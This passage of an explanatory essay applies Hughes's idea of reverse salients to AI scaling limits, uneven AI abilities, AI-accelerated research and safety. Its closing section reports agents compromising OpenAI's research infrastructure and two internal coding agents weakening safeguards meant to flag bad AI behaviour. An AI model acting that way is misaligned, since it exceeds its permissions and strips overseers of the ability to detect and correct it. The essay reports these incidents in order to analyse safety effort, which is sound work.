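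This is strong evidence that a lack of data has not yet halted pretraining, but it does not show that human text is plentiful. A better training method can change the constants in the formula, so that a model learns more from each token and the loss falls even if $D$ stays the same. OpenAI may also have used more synthetic data, and the fall in loss alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Synthetic data should work best for code, so a similar fall on Maltese or legal judgments would be more informative.

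If better methods are responsible, data fits Hughes's pattern more closely than chips, power or interconnects do. Researchers could not create another internet's worth of data, so they had to find another way to keep models improving.

### The forecast from 2024

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI tried to predict which of these inputs would hold AI back. It estimated the largest training run that each would allow by 2030.

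| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power | $2\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{30}$ |
| Chips | $1\times10^{29}$ to $5\times10^{30}$ |
| Data | $6\times10^{28}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ |
| Delays between chips | $3\times10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit scaling first, followed by chips. The limit from data was the most uncertain, and communication delays between chips would become a problem only much later. It expected training runs of about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP to be possible, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and enough for training compute to keep growing fourfold a year.

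Power has kept up so far. By the study's estimate, a run of that size would need about 200 times the power of a leading run in 2024, even with more efficient chips and longer training. Over six years, that means doubling every nine or ten months. According to Epoch AI's summary of September 2026, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The 2024 study's projection for American AI data centres was roughly 30 gigawatts by 2030, and worldwide capacity had already reached about that level by the end of 2025. Some of the expansion is still only planned. OpenAI's Stargate project should pass nine gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 were running in April 2026.

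The order of the first two constraints, power and chips, is harder to check. Grid problems and a memory shortage began at about the same time, and the International Energy Agency lists both. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, also lists chips and energy together as possible causes of a slowdown. The 2024 study suggested that power would be easier to expand than chip production, and the rush to build private power plants supports this. A lack of data has not stopped progress, at least on code. Nobody can yet judge the forecast about communication delays between chips, because it concerned training runs far larger than any in 2024.

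The study was about how large a single training run could be, which may no longer be the best question. Epoch AI noted in December 2025 that developers now put less of their effort into one huge run in one place. Work that they can spread over many sites needs less power at each site and can use weaker links between them, but it needs just as many chips.

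## Uneven AI abilities and whether one weak part stops the whole

A company with enough chips, power and data can still end up with a model that is excellent at one task and poor at another that people find no harder. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, and his co-authors named this pattern the "jagged frontier" in 2023. In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing in December 2025, he connected it to Hughes's reverse salients. He argued that most jobs need several abilities, so one weak ability can keep AI from doing the whole job. AI companies then concentrate on that weakness, and when they fix it, all the work it was blocking becomes possible at once.

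### Slides, medical reviews and drugs

Mollick's main example is slide decks. For over a year, chatbots had been able to summarise a book and plan a talk, but they made the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that works with a language model able to look things up. Its pictures were good enough, and their text legible enough, for Google's NotebookLM to draw each slide as a single image in almost any style. The summaries had not improved. Users could not edit the pictures, which created a new lag.

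This is good evidence that image quality had held slides back, since changing that one part improved the whole. It is weaker evidence that people worked on image quality because it was holding slides back. People wanted better pictures for many reasons, and Google may have given little thought to slides when it built the generator.

Mollick's second example is the Cochrane review, which combines the findings of studies on a medical question. A team used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 of these reviews in two days, a job that would take people about 12 work-years. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. However, it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but Mollick concludes that an expert still has to deal with them.

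Here the weak part prevented full automation but left most of the gain intact. It still limits how large the gain can be. If a person must spend 5% of the original time on awkward cases, the work becomes only 20 times faster, even if an AI does everything else instantly.

Drug approval is harder to speed up. AI can find promising drugs much faster than older methods, but doctors still have to recruit patients, dose them and monitor them, and the American regulator still requires people to review applications. Mollick argues that if AI produced ten times as many good candidates, the rate of approval would become the constraint. AI companies cannot remove that constraint by training a better model, much as British engineers could not overcome London's local boundaries with new inventions. But AI could improve the candidates instead of adding more. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so better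 candidates would yield more medicines from the same number of trials.

Mollick describes a reverse salient as "the one technical or social problem" that holds a system back. Hughes pictured an irregular front with several lags at once, so Mollick's version is closer to the idea of a bottleneck, which Hughes thought too simple. The difference matters because fixing one of several about equally bad weaknesses achieves little. A fix produces a sudden advance only if the next-worst weakness is much less serious, as it was with slides.

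There are reasons to expect several weak parts. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, points out that developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code, but they have no such check for business strategy. Other work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Toner describes a colleague who manages university grants and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. AI also does worse where opponents are trying to trick it, and many jobs include physical work. Toner does not think these things are beyond AI, but she thinks the abilities may arrive at very different times.

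One reply is that AI will fix its own weaknesses once it can do AI research. That makes AI research a useful test, because that job also has many parts.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (November 2026), tried to measure how coding agents speed up its own researchers and where they fall short. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

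| Work that researchers gave to agents | Share completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four human hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25%, August to October |

The rise since March may overstate the improvement in the agents, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them. The gap between 79% and 25% clearly shows uneven abilities, but we can't infer from it which task holds research back. If researchers spend little time on serving code, a low success rate there slows them down little.

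In an earlier report with the same main title, from September 2026, OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. Some older bottlenecks had already eased. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but fewer people were coming because agents were good at fixing these problems, and one team had stopped holding them. But high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced.

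Research judgement may be the next component to lag. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tackled the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. OpenAI's staff made similar complaints in interviews, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This weakness may therefore already be shrinking.

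Checking AI results could also fall behind. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI expects AI research to face a similar burden as agents propose more improvements than people can easily review.

Despite these weak parts, research as a whole seems to have sped up. METR sent staff to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to interview about fifteen employees and examine internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3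 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

The number is based mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

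Benchmarks may also overstate AI's abilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with a figure from OpenAI's internal work for the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the internal figure. This doesn't rule out a doubling in the rate of progress, since a measure can be far too high and still grow at the right speed. But Naam also found that the internal figure was growing much more slowly than forecasts had predicted.

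### When a weak part stops the whole

Ten times as many bicycle frames will not produce more bicycles if the number of wheels stays the same. Ten times as much gas may well produce more electricity even if the supply of coal stays the same. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A standard formula for the output $Y$ of two equally weighted inputs, here compute $K$ and research labour $L$, is

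$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac12 L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The formula gives the smaller input when $\sigma = 0$ and $\sqrt{KL}$ when $\sigma = 1$. Suppose both inputs start at 1, and AI then multiplies research labour while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Output if labour rises tenfold | Highest possible output | Labour needed to triple output |
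|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | Impossible |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 9 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit | 6.1 times |

A weak part stops the whole only when the elasticity is zero. Between zero and 1, it limits how far the whole can improve. Above 1, it makes progress take more resources but doesn't stop it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used an elasticity of 1 to work out what METR's estimate implies about researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If compute accounts for between a third and a half of the usual progress and its growth does not change, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Researchers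 also need compute for their experiments, so if labour and compute are equally important, doubling research output takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. She then raised her estimate to about ten times the labour, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, the same improvement in methods would take only 3.3 to 6.1 times the labour, but with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. METR's central estimate is therefore evidence against an elasticity as low as 0.5, at least with equal weights. The figure of 1.4 is not, because methods would then need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is below the ceiling.

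The other evidence for a tenfold increase in labour is mixed. Anthropic's staff informally put their speedup at about twelvefold, according to Cotra. But The Rundown AI reports that Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction. If that work had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, people would have worked about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold increase, AI must also greatly speed up the work that people still lead.

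A survey of 101 people at OpenAI also suggests a lower number. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents could match the full team without them, agents would multiply each person's work by $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may value colleagues for judgement that agents lack. OpenAI may also differ from Anthropic, but 1.7 is still far below ten.

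Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity itself from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies respond to prices. If a company keeps its costs down, its ratio of compute to labour follows

$$\frac{K}{L} \propto \left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. A company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy far more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper.

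Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of about 2.6 when they counted all research compute alike, but about zero when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models. Chips got cheaper, but leading models grew so much that each full-scale experiment became more expensive, and companies did not cut the number of experiments per researcher to match.

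The two results differ on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The first is the better guide if tricks that work on small models usually work on large ones, since researchers can then learn a lot from small tests, and the second is better if many tricks fail at full scale. Four companies provide little data for settling this. Neither number can hold everywhere. With any elasticity above 1, the formula implies that researchers could make progress with no compute, which is absurd.

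An elasticity near zero is hard to reconcile with METR's doubling unless agents make compute go further as well as add labour. An agent that notices a failing training run early saves the compute that the rest of the run would have used, and monitoring runs is what OpenAI's agents do best. The effective supply of compute would then have grown too, so research could speed up even though labour cannot replace compute.

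### Safety as a possible reverse salient

Hughes did not write about AI safety, so applying his idea to it is an inference. If effort goes to whatever blocks a system's goal, weak safety should attract much more effort when it stops a company from releasing or using its models than when it endangers only other people.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 fit the first half of this. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its staff's contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise in any research area it tracks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed this partly to the aftermath of a July incident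 involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and partly to new hires and staff who changed fields. Some of the increase may have come before the incident, since the figure covers the period from January.

A later restriction had a different effect. In August OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, and restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, computing capacity for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Because total capacity fell so little, the restriction probably put less pressure on the company to solve the underlying problem than a general halt would have.

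Progress in one part can also damage another, as when iron hulls disturbed ships' compasses. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A company that relies more on agents may therefore need better monitoring just to stay as safe as it was.

In its September report, OpenAI also promised to respond to unacceptable risks, if necessary by slowing or stopping development or release of systems it could not safeguard well enough. If a company keeps such a promise and cannot sell its best model until it is safe, safety becomes a reverse salient in the full sense, and Hughes's mechanism suggests that money and talent will move into safety work.

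A company could also change the goal and keep the model for internal use. If it wants faster research more than sales, it may see no lag in a model that speeds up research, even if the model is unfit for release. But keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The trouble behind OpenAI's July shutdown began inside the company and stopped work there. A company that used its model only internally would probably still work on safety, but its critical problem would be containing the model well enough for employees to use it. Engineers could solve that problem without making the model safe for anyone else.

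Outside rules could make the goals of safety and progress harder to separate. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If such rules covered internal use as well as release, a company could not avoid them by using its best model only internally.
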